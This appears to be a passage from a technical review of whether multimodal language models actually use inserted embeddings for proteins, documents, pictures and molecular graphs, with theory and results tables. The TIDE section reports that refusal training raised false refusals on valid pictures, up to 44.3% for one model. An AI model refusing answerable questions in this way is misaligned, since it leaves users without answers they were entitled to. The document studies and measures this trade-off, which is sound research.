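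The learned weight α sets how much of the new direction comes from the protein, and the second formula restores the original length.

Training has three stages:

1. A regression fits W and b so that δ approximates the state that the language model computes at a protein's name when the name follows a description of the protein.
2. The researchers test each layer separately and choose six.
3. They train the connector on descriptions, yes-or-no questions and comparisons between proteins, with gradients passing through the frozen language model.

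The training set had about 184,000 proteins. The researchers excluded test proteins from it, along with proteins whose sequences were similar to theirs.

They scored each protein by log p(yes) − log p(no) and measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen protein whose correct answer is yes scores higher than one whose correct answer is no, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the proteins get the same question, so a model that ignored the vectors and used only the text would give every protein the same score, for an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

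With Kimi K2.6, the three protein connectors averaged 0.92–0.93 and the molecule connectors 0.87–0.93 on the kinds of question used in training. A connector doesn't receive the question, so it computes the same δ for a protein whatever the prompt asks. The language model therefore has to pick out the information the question calls for, and the connector can't succeed by pushing it towards "yes" or "no".

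With larger encoders and four positions per item, Kimi did as well on these questions as classifiers trained directly on the encoders' output. The image models that Fu and colleagues studied had done much worse than their own encoders.

Kimi also answered types of questions that the researchers had left out of the third training stage, such as which group of organisms a protein comes from or whether it has more than 320 amino acids. With the larger protein encoder, the mean AUROC on new protein questions was 0.88, compared with 0.96 for classifiers trained on those questions. Results for molecules varied more. With the standard connectors, AUROC was 0.89–0.93 for whether a molecule's mass exceeds 329 daltons and 0.65–0.72 for whether it is a drug, but close to chance for whether it is a metabolite.

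These questions were not entirely new. Golkar and colleagues filtered the training descriptions, but they estimate that up to 0.1% of training examples still revealed the relevant property, and correlated clues may remain. The third stage also worsened performance on most of the new molecule questions, so the connectors had partly specialised in the questions they trained on.

### Re-paired molecules and inferred names

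In a harder test, Golkar and colleagues asked the language model whether a protein catalyses a reaction involving a particular molecule. They had trained the protein and molecule connectors separately, and never on questions of this kind. Only the language model receives both vectors, so no other component can relate them.

Each group of test questions starts with two true pairs, protein A with molecule a and protein B with molecule b. Swapping the molecules gives two false pairs, Ab and Ba. The researchers counted how often the model scored a true pair above a false pair that shares its protein or its molecule.

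A model can't raise this result above chance by favoring particular proteins or molecules. Suppose its score for a pair were just f(protein) + g(molecule), perhaps because some molecules take part in many reactions. Then Aa would score higher than Ab only if g(a) is greater than g(b), and Bb would score higher than Ba only if g(b) is greater than g(a). Exactly one of these comparisons is correct, or both are ties and each counts as half. The same holds for the two comparisons that share a molecule, so the result is always 0.5.

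Gemma 3 4B scored near chance. Kimi reached about 0.57 with molecules that were absent from the connector's training and 0.59 with familiar ones. These effects are small, but the version with larger encoders, four positions per item and nonlinear connectors raised the scores to 0.75 and 0.80. It is unclear which of these changes helped most. The researchers counted a pair as false if the database didn't list it, so some of the false pairs may really react.

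A second control tests whether the models just recover a name from the vector and answer from what they already associate with it, as LIT apparently did with people's names. This is plausible because LIP's first training stage fits the vectors to the model's states at protein names.

Golkar and colleagues asked each model to name the protein, replaced the vector with that name, and repeated the questions. AUROC fell for all three models, so the vector had given them information that the inferred name did not. Because the inferred name may have been wrong, the researchers also compared proteins with identical names in the database. An answer based on the name alone would score exactly 0.5 on these comparisons. With the vectors, all three models scored above 0.5 on questions about lineage and length, and Kimi scored highest.

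### Reasoning in writing makes the answers worse

Writing out reasoning before answering usually helps language models, but with LIP it lowered AUROC on protein questions for all three models, which wrote up to 200 tokens of reasoning. When the prompt gave Kimi the protein's true name instead of the vector, reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.03, so the questions themselves do not explain the drop. The 200-token limit may have contributed, since it cut off some of the reasoning.

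One possible explanation comes from the models' written reasoning, which regularly treated the vector as a name that the user had typed. In one case the name was correct (parvalbumin beta), but in another the model wrote that the user was asking about "Biotin-16-XX" when the vector represented a toxin. Golkar and colleagues suggest that the model then reasons mainly from the name and underuses the vector's other information, which would mean that it is falling back on text it wrote itself.

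Other results also limit how far we can generalize from LIP to models in general. Giving Kimi vectors from three protein encoders at once improved its AUROC, but a separate test with criteria set in advance did not confirm the benefit. Gemma 3 4B did worse with all three together than with any one alone.

Performance also depends on where the vectors are inserted. In a comparison on Gemma 3 12B, AUROC was lowest with a single vector at the input, higher with a single vector at the best later layer, higher again with six vectors at the input, and highest with one position written at six layers. Systems such as LLaVA, which insert vectors only at the input, may therefore benefit less from a comparable encoder.

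### What one vector keeps of a document

LIP's test questions concern general properties, which a single vector can summarise, whereas questions about a document often depend on one name or date. *xRAG* replaces a document with a single vector, which a projector computes from the document's retrieval embedding (the vector a search system uses to find it). *xRAG* trains only the projector and keeps the answering model frozen. The paper compares this vector with the full text and with no document.

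In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison with longer texts. The table gives accuracy for versions of Mistral-7B. The last column shows how much of the improvement from the full text remained when one vector replaced that text.

| Questions | Test by | No document | One vector | Full text | Share of the gain kept |
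|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | *xRAG* | 57.1% | 65.8% | 65.9% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | *xRAG* | 30.3% | 39.1% | 42.7% | 71% |
| FactKG (checking claims) | *xRAG* | 54.8% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 64% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | *xRAG* | 27.0% | 34.1% | 38.8% | 60% |
| TriviaQA | Łajewska and colleagues | 59.0% | 69.1% | 77.3% | 55% |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | Łajewska and colleagues | 27.6% | 37.4% | 77.2% | 20% |
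| HotpotQA, all paragraphs | Łajewska and colleagues | 27.6% | 29.7% | 66.4% | 5% |

The two sets of results are compatible. In the *xRAG* tests, the document was the top search result, a passage of about 180 tokens that often may not have contained the answer, so the full text added only 9 to 13 points. A vector that captured the topic could keep much of that gain. Łajewska and colleagues instead used the documents supplied with the questions. On HotpotQA, the full text added 39 to 50 points, and most of that gain disappeared when a single vector had to represent hundreds of words or more.

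Some of the gain over answering without a document could come from training, since the projector might learn to improve answers regardless of the document. *xRAG* checks this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the same data. Across four question sets, the original model averaged 37.3% without a document, the fine-tuned one 39.8%, and the model with the projected vector 44.6%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from reading the vector. On Web Questions, however, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the one with the vector, so the gain there doesn't show that the model read the vector. Swapping in another document's vector would have been a more direct test.

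Łajewska and colleagues also asked the model to write out the text that a vector represented. It usually got the general topic right, but on texts from outside the projector's training data it recovered only 28% of the entities, such as names, dates and numbers. It tended to invent details to fill the gaps. An automated check scored the model's answers on whether the source supported their claims. For conversational questions, the score was 0.93 with the full text and 0.45 with the vector. For summaries of scientific papers, it fell from 0.97 to 0.39.

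Using one vector per sentence worsened results at first, because the projector had trained on longer passages and the model had rarely been given several vectors at once. Łajewska and colleagues retrained the projector, first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. With sentence-level vectors, the share of entities recovered rose from 13% to 50%. Accuracy on HotpotQA's relevant paragraphs was 46.2%, compared with 37.5% for the original method in the same test. Much of the loss therefore came from how the vectors were made, not from a limit on what the frozen model could read.

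Whether a vector is good enough also depends on the question. Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected questions that the *xRAG* model answered correctly with the full text, then trained probes to predict which ones it would get wrong with the vector. Probes given only the document's vectors had an AUROC of 0.65–0.69, and adding the question's vectors raised it to 0.70–0.73. Belikova and colleagues call these errors "overflow", meaning that the vector no longer contains the information needed to answer the question. Their definition doesn't establish that the information was missing, because it would also count cases in which the vector contained it but the model failed to use it.

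A vector's weak influence on the model can look like an advantage. Retrieved documents are sometimes irrelevant or misleading, so adding their full text to the larger Mixtral model's input left only 75.2% of previously correct answers correct. Adding the vector instead left 84.9% correct. *xRAG* presents this as robustness, but the vector also corrected fewer wrong answers than the full text did. One would expect both results if the model gave the vector less weight than the text.

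### Conditions the successes share

In all these experiments, the text alone did not determine the answer. Training also pushed the projector to produce informative vectors, because the model could not reproduce a passage or describe an unnamed protein without them. The results therefore show that a model can read an inserted embedding, but not that it will do so when the text already suggests an answer.

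The researchers also fitted the vectors to the language model that would read them, in most cases by sending gradients through that model while training the vectors or the projector. This isn't always necessary. LIP's regression stage fitted the vectors by having them imitate the model's own states, and its connectors supported some correct predictions before any gradients were sent through the model.

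To answer new kinds of question, models also needed practice with varied requests. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a failure without such practice, in which a compressor had learned only to produce vectors from which a frozen model could reproduce a document. When the prompt told the model to disregard the document and output a certain string of random letters, it reproduced the document anyway. It followed the instruction when given the same document as ordinary text. When the model was given the compressed vectors, its attention was concentrated on them, with little on the instruction. Like LLaGA, it read its vectors but did not follow the request.

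The *xRAG* projector also starts by learning to reproduce passages. After this stage alone, the model averaged 37.9% on the four sets of questions, barely above the 37.3% it scored with no document. A second stage of training on only summaries, with no question answering, raised the average to 43.4%. This is close to the 44.6% reached with the full mixture of summaries, reading comprehension and general questions. The second stage therefore seems to have taught the projector to make vectors the model could use, rather than how to do a particular task.

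## Why training lets a model ignore the embedding, and what changes that

In most of the successful cases above, a model that ignored the inserted vectors would have failed its training task. But in ordinary training on questions about pictures, learning to use the picture improves the model's results only slightly if the text usually suggests the right answer.

### What a model loses by ignoring the picture

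Ahmed and colleagues worked out how large this improvement can be, using two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of whichever outcome occurs, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Conditional mutual information measures how much a picture V reduces the uncertainty about an answer A for someone who already knows the question Q:

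I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the answer given only the question, and the second is its entropy given both the question and the picture.

The usual training loss is the average of −log p(A | Q, V), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The result follows in three steps:

1. For a fixed question and picture, the expected loss equals the entropy of the true answer probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them and the model's probabilities. This divergence is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore gives the true probabilities, and its average loss is H(A | Q, V).
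2. A model that ignores the picture gives the same probabilities whatever the picture shows. By the same argument, the best it can do is to give the true probabilities for the question alone, and its average loss is H(A | Q).
3. The difference between the two losses is I(A; V | Q).

Suppose a training set contains many photographs of travellers beside a car, each paired with the question "Are they loading luggage?" The answer is yes 90% of the time, and the picture always shows which answer is correct. The best text-only model gives "yes" a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.152 bits when the answer is yes and 3.322 bits when it is no, for an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. A model that uses the pictures perfectly has a loss of zero, so the gap between the two models is 0.469 bits per answer. If each answer is a 20-token sentence and the other 19 tokens don't depend on the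 picture, the gap averages only about 0.023 bits per token.

Ahmed and colleagues call a model a "mirage solution" if it ignores the picture but comes within a small tolerance of the lowest possible loss. When pictures add little information, such a model exists, and a low training loss can't rule it out. But as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that training will produce one. Even a small difference in loss favours the model that reads pictures. In the luggage example, most of the loss comes from the one answer in ten that is no, and gradient descent can learn from errors that rare.

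They suggest that the language model's earlier training makes it more likely to rely on the text. The model can already make good guesses from text before it sees its first picture, which leaves less error for the image pathway to correct. In the luggage example, the gradient on the model's score for "yes" is the difference between the probability it gives and the correct value, 1 or 0. If the model starts at 50%, the size of this difference is 0.5 for every example. Once the model has learned from the text to say 90%, the average size is only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Using the picture can still reduce the loss, but training pushes the model less strongly towards doing so. This explanation is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

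### When the picture has plenty to add

A large gap doesn't guarantee that a model will use the picture, either. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained language models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters from scratch on text and pictures together. A single linear layer, rather than an encoder, turned patches of pixels into input vectors. Every billion training tokens, they measured the loss on the same text with the real picture, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey picture. They measured loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

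A 323-million-parameter model's loss on pictures of documents fell by 0.83 nats per token between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. Yet replacing the document with a grey picture never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting the text better without using the picture. Across six types of picture, the real picture lowered the final loss by 3% (screenshots) to 46% (charts).

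The documents did contain useful information. When Ge and colleagues put a frozen, pretrained encoder in front of the same model and repeated the training, the real picture lowered the loss on documents by 47%, compared with 6–8% without the encoder. The picture also raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it. Doubling the amount of training on text in pictures didn't help. Larger public models without encoders do use the layout of documents, so the small models probably failed because the information was hard to learn from pixels at that stage.

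Two of their runs show that the loss is a poor measure of how much a model uses pictures. The runs ended with almost identical losses, 1.432 and 1.433 nats, but the model trained with larger batches depended less on the arrangement of the picture for every type of image.

These measurements don't estimate I(A; V | Q), which depends on the data, not on any model. *VIG* (2026) warns that a model trained with pictures may behave unusually without them, so the change in its uncertainty need not match the true gap. Ge and colleagues checked for this by using another document instead of a grey picture. The loss rose by 0.89 nats with the encoder and 0.09 without it, close to the 0.82 and 0.10 for the grey picture.

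Accuracy has a similar problem, because a small gain from adding pictures can mean that the models couldn't interpret them, even if the pictures had a lot to add. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models questions from ten sources, with and without the pictures. The average gain from the pictures ranged from 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM, the medical benchmark, to 77 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. But in the *Mirage* tests, Gemini-3-Pro gained 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM.

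One remedy is to train on examples where the picture matters more. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) selects training data by comparing a model's loss on each answer with and without the picture. It makes this comparison after the projector's first stage of training, because before then the model can't interpret the image vectors, so the difference in loss would be a poor measure of how much the picture matters.

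### Measuring grounding, and filling in a missing picture

Ahmed and colleagues define a model's grounding as the average change in its answer probabilities when another picture replaces the original:

G = E[KL(p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′))].

Here V′ is sampled independently from the pictures that could accompany the same question. Grounding is zero only if the picture never affects the answer probabilities.

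In the luggage example, two randomly chosen pictures call for different answers 18% of the time. If a model always assigns 99% probability to the answer its picture shows, the divergence is about 6.5 bits in those cases and zero otherwise, so its grounding is about 1.17 bits. A model that always assigned 99% to the wrong answer would have the same grounding. This measures how much the answers depend on the picture, but not whether they fit it, and the share of answers that change in a substitution test has the same limitation.

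A second result concerns pictures that are missing or wrong. Ordinary training data contain only pictures that belong with their questions, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with any other input. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it had filled in a likely picture. If p̂(v | q) is the model's estimate of which pictures go with a question, its answer without a picture would be

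p(a | q, no picture) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv.

If a user asked about a fracture in an X-ray but sent no X-ray, the model would answer as though it had a typical X-ray for that question. Pictures often enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, so the picture its answer assumes would tend to show a disease. This would fit the *Mirage* tests, in which models reported alarming findings.

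However, the formula is an assumption about how models behave and doesn't follow from the theorem. It is also hard to test from answers alone. If the model estimates the likely pictures accurately, averaging over them gives exactly p(a | q), the same probabilities a model would give if it guessed from the text without representing any picture. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence from inside the model.

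### Training with blank and wrong pictures

If training never covers missing or mismatched pictures, one solution is to add them. Ahmed and colleagues did this with a method called TIDE. They took 3,000 questions from ten sources, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames, and used each question four times:

- with its own picture
- with a black picture
- with a wrong picture from the same field
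- with a wrong picture from another field

The target was the normal answer in the first case and, in the other three, a refusal saying that the picture is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

Training has two stages. The first changes only the projector, without using the answers, so that a question's representation becomes more similar to that of its own picture than to those of four other pictures. The second freezes the projector and trains small additions to the language model on all four versions of each question.

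They tested the method on 1,000 other questions, again in four versions. GPT-5.5 judged each reply using a caption of the picture the model had received. A reply to a blank or wrong picture generally counted as unsupported unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the picture showed.

The rate of unsupported answers fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten base models. It was 45.0–88.2% before training and 2.9–18.1% after. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

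| Picture | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answers | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, another field | Unsupported answers | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Unsupported answers | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

GPT-5.5 overestimated how often answers were unsupported. On a sample of replies that people also labelled, it put the rate at 39.0%, compared with 24.6% for the human labels. But the rate also fell sharply under the human labels, from 39.4% for the original Qwen model to 11.8% for one of the trained versions.

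The main drawback is that the models refuse more questions they could have answered. Across the four Qwen runs, false refusals on valid pictures ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the models refused most often in the runs with the fewest unsupported answers. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, false refusals reached 44.3% and accuracy on valid pictures fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Much of the variation seems to come from how readily a model refuses. In one Qwen run, lowering the probability of the first word of a refusal cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%.

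Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage with different training data to find out which examples mattered. They measured the results on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, another field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct pictures only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
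| Correct and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong picture | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Refusals for unanswerable questions about correct pictures | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

(The three middle columns give the rate of unsupported answers.)

Training only on valid pictures made the problem much worse, although accuracy on valid pictures rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. This may be partly because the training answers were short, with a median of three tokens, which left little room to mention a problem with the picture. Just telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%.

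The last row shows that refusal training has to include pictures that don't support the question. These needn't be carefully chosen, since two random wrong pictures worked about as well as one from the same field and one from a different field.

### Learning to decline and learning to read

TIDE clearly makes models better at declining to answer, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at reading pictures. On valid pictures, the four Qwen runs scored between 45.7% and 52.6%, compared with 47.0% for the original model. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2% in one run, while accuracy barely changed, from 56.3% to 56.7%.

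A model can decline appropriately by checking whether a picture suits the question, but it could still answer from the text when the picture is suitable. A separate program can do the checking. Ahmed and colleagues put SigLIP, a network that scores how well pictures and texts match, in front of the original Qwen model and rejected poor matches. Without any change to the language model, unsupported answers fell to 6.0%, the same as in one of the TIDE runs, with slightly fewer false refusals (25.8% against 29.2%). However, TIDE kept more correct answers in this comparison, and on most other models it produced fewer unsupported answers than SigLIP at the same rate of false refusals.

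The theorem's own remedy aims more directly at reading. For each of K candidate pictures, it computes

s(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank),

which measures how much the picture raises the probability of the correct answer compared with a blank one. The loss is −log[exp s(v₀)/Σₖ exp s(vₖ)], where v₀ is the correct picture and the sum covers all the candidates. A model that ignores pictures gives all of them the same score, so its loss is log K, or 2.32 bits with five candidates. A model that uses pictures can do better. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if pictures carry any information about the answer, no model that ignores them can minimise the sum of this contrast and the usual loss.

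This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because such a model doesn't minimise the usual loss either. The contrast helps only by increasing the extra loss from ignoring the picture, and another part of the same theorem limits that increase to I(A; V | Q), provided the wrong pictures are ones that could have accompanied the question. If the contrast has a weight of λ, the total gap is therefore at most (1 + λ) · I(A; V | Q). With equal weights, the gap in the luggage example could at most double, to 0.938 bits. The contrast can strengthen an existing reason to use pictures, but it has almost no effect when they add almost no information about the answer to what the text already provides.

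When Ahmed and colleagues trained a projector directly on this contrast, unsupported answers fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The experiment was preliminary, with one model and a judge that saw only the reply. The small effect is unsurprising because the blank-picture term is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the contrast trains the model to recognise which picture best supports an answer, but not to refuse when none does. They report no accuracy for this version, so it may have read pictures better without refusing more often.

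The theorem doesn't cover the first stage of TIDE, which contrasts pictures with questions instead of answers. On its own, this stage raised the Qwen model's rate of unsupported answers from 45.0% to 72.6%. The second stage alone did about as well as both stages together in the Qwen experiments, so the benefit seems to come mainly from its practice with blank and wrong pictures.

### Molecules that the text already describes

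The gap formula also applies when one input nearly repeats another. I(A; V | Q) cannot exceed H(V | Q), the uncertainty about V that remains once Q is known. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) applies this reasoning to robots, with the roles of text and picture reversed. In most robot training data, many camera frames come with a single instruction, so the view almost determines the instruction. A robot model can then ignore the instruction with little increase in training loss.

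Some molecule models are an extreme case. *Mol-LLM* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model each molecule twice, once in SELFIES, a text notation for its atoms and bonds, and once as 32 inserted embeddings from a graph encoder. Software converts the SELFIES text into the graph, so the text determines the graph and the gap is exactly zero. The graph can still help a real model, because some features may be easier to extract from the encoder's output than from a long string of symbols.

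The order of training also favours the text. The language model first learns all the tasks from the SELFIES text alone. The network that connects it to the graph encoder starts training inside the full model only after that, so the language model has already learned to answer without the graph vectors by the time it receives them.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the model used the graph by replacing some of the molecule's substructures in it and leaving the text unchanged. They then compared the probability the model assigned to the correct answer with each graph. Their score is about 0.5 if the model can't distinguish the two graphs and 1 if the correct answer is always more probable with the original. After ordinary training, the model could hardly distinguish them on most tasks, a failure they call "graph bypass".

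An earlier result suggested the same thing. In *Exploring Hierarchical Molecular Graph Representation in Multimodal LLMs*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged all of a molecule's graph vectors into one. Their model still predicted the exact product of a chemical reaction 55.6% of the time, the same as with all the vectors. The model also received the molecules as SELFIES text, which may explain why averaging made so little difference. But a single vector can carry a lot of information, so this is weaker evidence than a test that replaces the graph with a wrong one.

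Lee and colleagues' remedy is preference training between right and wrong graphs. For a correct answer y, they define a reward for each graph g:

r(g) = (β/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | g, text, earlier answer tokens).

Dividing by the answer's length |y| makes short and long answers comparable, and β is a constant. They then add the following term to the usual loss, where σ is the logistic function:

−log σ(min(r(g_right) − r(g_wrong), λ|r(g_right)|) − γ).

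This term is small when the correct answer is more likely with the right graph than with the wrong one by more than a margin γ, which the method adapts to each task. It is easier to widen this gap by making the answer less likely with the wrong graph than by making it more likely with the right one, so the cap λ|r(g_right)| limits how much that shortcut can reduce the term.

After this training, the model usually gave the correct answer a higher likelihood with the right graph, so it must have extracted something from the graph vectors. But it could still take its answers from the text. In every altered example, the graph disagrees with the SELFIES text, so a model could succeed by detecting the disagreement and becoming less confident. Similarly, a model could do well with TIDE by checking whether the picture suits the question.

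Better predictions would be more convincing evidence, but the results are mixed. An earlier version of the paper compared the full model with one given only SELFIES text.

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in fat versus water (Lipo) | Error, lower is better | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | Error, lower is better | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier (BBBP) | AUROC × 100 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
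| Blocking the enzyme BACE-1 (BACE) | AUROC × 100 | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Predicting reaction products | Exact matches | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Describing a molecule | BLEU-2 | 0.587 | 0.560 |

The large improvement on Lipo suggests the graph helped with that task. But the full model differs from the text-only one in both its input and its training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

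### Making a graph model reconstruct its input

Another approach is to train the language model to preserve the information in its graph tokens. *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RGLM, which uses LLaGA's tree template and adds a second training task. The language model produces a final state at each graph token's position, but ordinary training doesn't use these states as outputs. RGLM averages the states that belong to the same node and trains small networks to reconstruct the graph from them.

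The method has three variants. RGLM-Decoder reconstructs each node's original text vector and predicts which nodes are linked. RGLM-Similarizer is trained to match the node vectors of a separate, pretrained graph network. RGLM-Denoiser uses the states to remove noise from those vectors. Each variant's total loss is the usual text loss plus a weighted reconstruction loss.

The theoretical argument again starts from conditional mutual information, this time between the next word and the graph states given the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues split it into several terms, including one for the link between the graph and the word and another for the link between the earlier text and the word. They argue that ordinary training neglects the first. Their derivation shows that lowering the loss raises the total, but it gives no reason why training should neglect one term. They also prove that the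 conditional mutual information can't exceed the information the states contain about the graph, and reconstruction is meant to raise that limit. A higher limit allows the model to use more of the graph when it answers, but doesn't ensure that it will.

The table compares the accuracy of RGLM-Decoder, the best variant overall, with that of LLaGA.

| Dataset | Category, LLaGA | Category, RGLM-Decoder | Links, LLaGA | Links, RGLM-Decoder |
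|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.75% | 89.85% | 82.21% | 88.97% |
| Pubmed | 90.34% | 91.15% | 91.78% | 94.84% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 74.61% | 75.00% | – | – |
| Reddit | 66.38% | 68.64% | 79.73% | 81.90% |

RGLM also trains small additions to the language model, whereas the original LLaGA trains only its projector, and this could explain some of RGLM's gains. But removing the reconstruction loss from RGLM lowered its accuracy, so reconstruction seems to help. The gains are larger for predicting links, as expected, because RGLM-Decoder trains on almost the same task during reconstruction. The other two variants have some extra help in predicting categories, because the graph network they are trained to match was itself trained on category labels.

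As evidence that RGLM uses graphs more than LLaGA does, the paper also reports higher attention from the last prompt position to the graph tokens. Attention alone is weak evidence, and the experiments don't test RGLM with another node's tokens or with altered links.

It is also unclear whether LLaGA had the problem that RGLM is meant to solve, since LLaGA's answers already depended on its graph tokens. In GTEval, it failed to follow new requests, which reconstruction doesn't train a model to do. RGLM was not among the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested there.

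### Which gains a substitution test supports

The four changes to training address different problems, and the evidence for them varies accordingly.

| Change | Tested on | Substitution test | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder (Ge and colleagues) | Six types of picture | Grey, shuffled and other pictures | The model uses much more information from the picture, especially in documents |
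| Blank and wrong pictures in training (Ahmed and colleagues) | Questions from ten sources, plus MMStar | Blank and wrong pictures | The model declines more often when the picture doesn't support the question |
| Preference for the right graph (Lee and colleagues) | Molecular properties, reactions and descriptions | Altered graphs with unchanged text | The model distinguishes right graphs from altered ones |
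| Reconstruction of the graph (RGLM) | Categories and links in citation and social networks | None | Nothing directly; the evidence is higher accuracy and more attention to graph tokens |

The encoder result is the most direct evidence of better reading, because the real picture also made the digits in the model's answers more accurate. The substitutes in the next two rows closely resemble those used in training, although MMStar provides a partial check for TIDE.

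A stronger test of Mol-LLM would keep the SELFIES text, insert the graph of a molecule with a different known property, and record whether the prediction moves towards that property or only becomes less certain. For RGLM, the natural test is to change the links but keep the papers' text vectors, as GTEval did with LLaGA. If the reconstruction loss has made RGLM rely more on the links, its accuracy should fall further than that of the same model trained without that loss.
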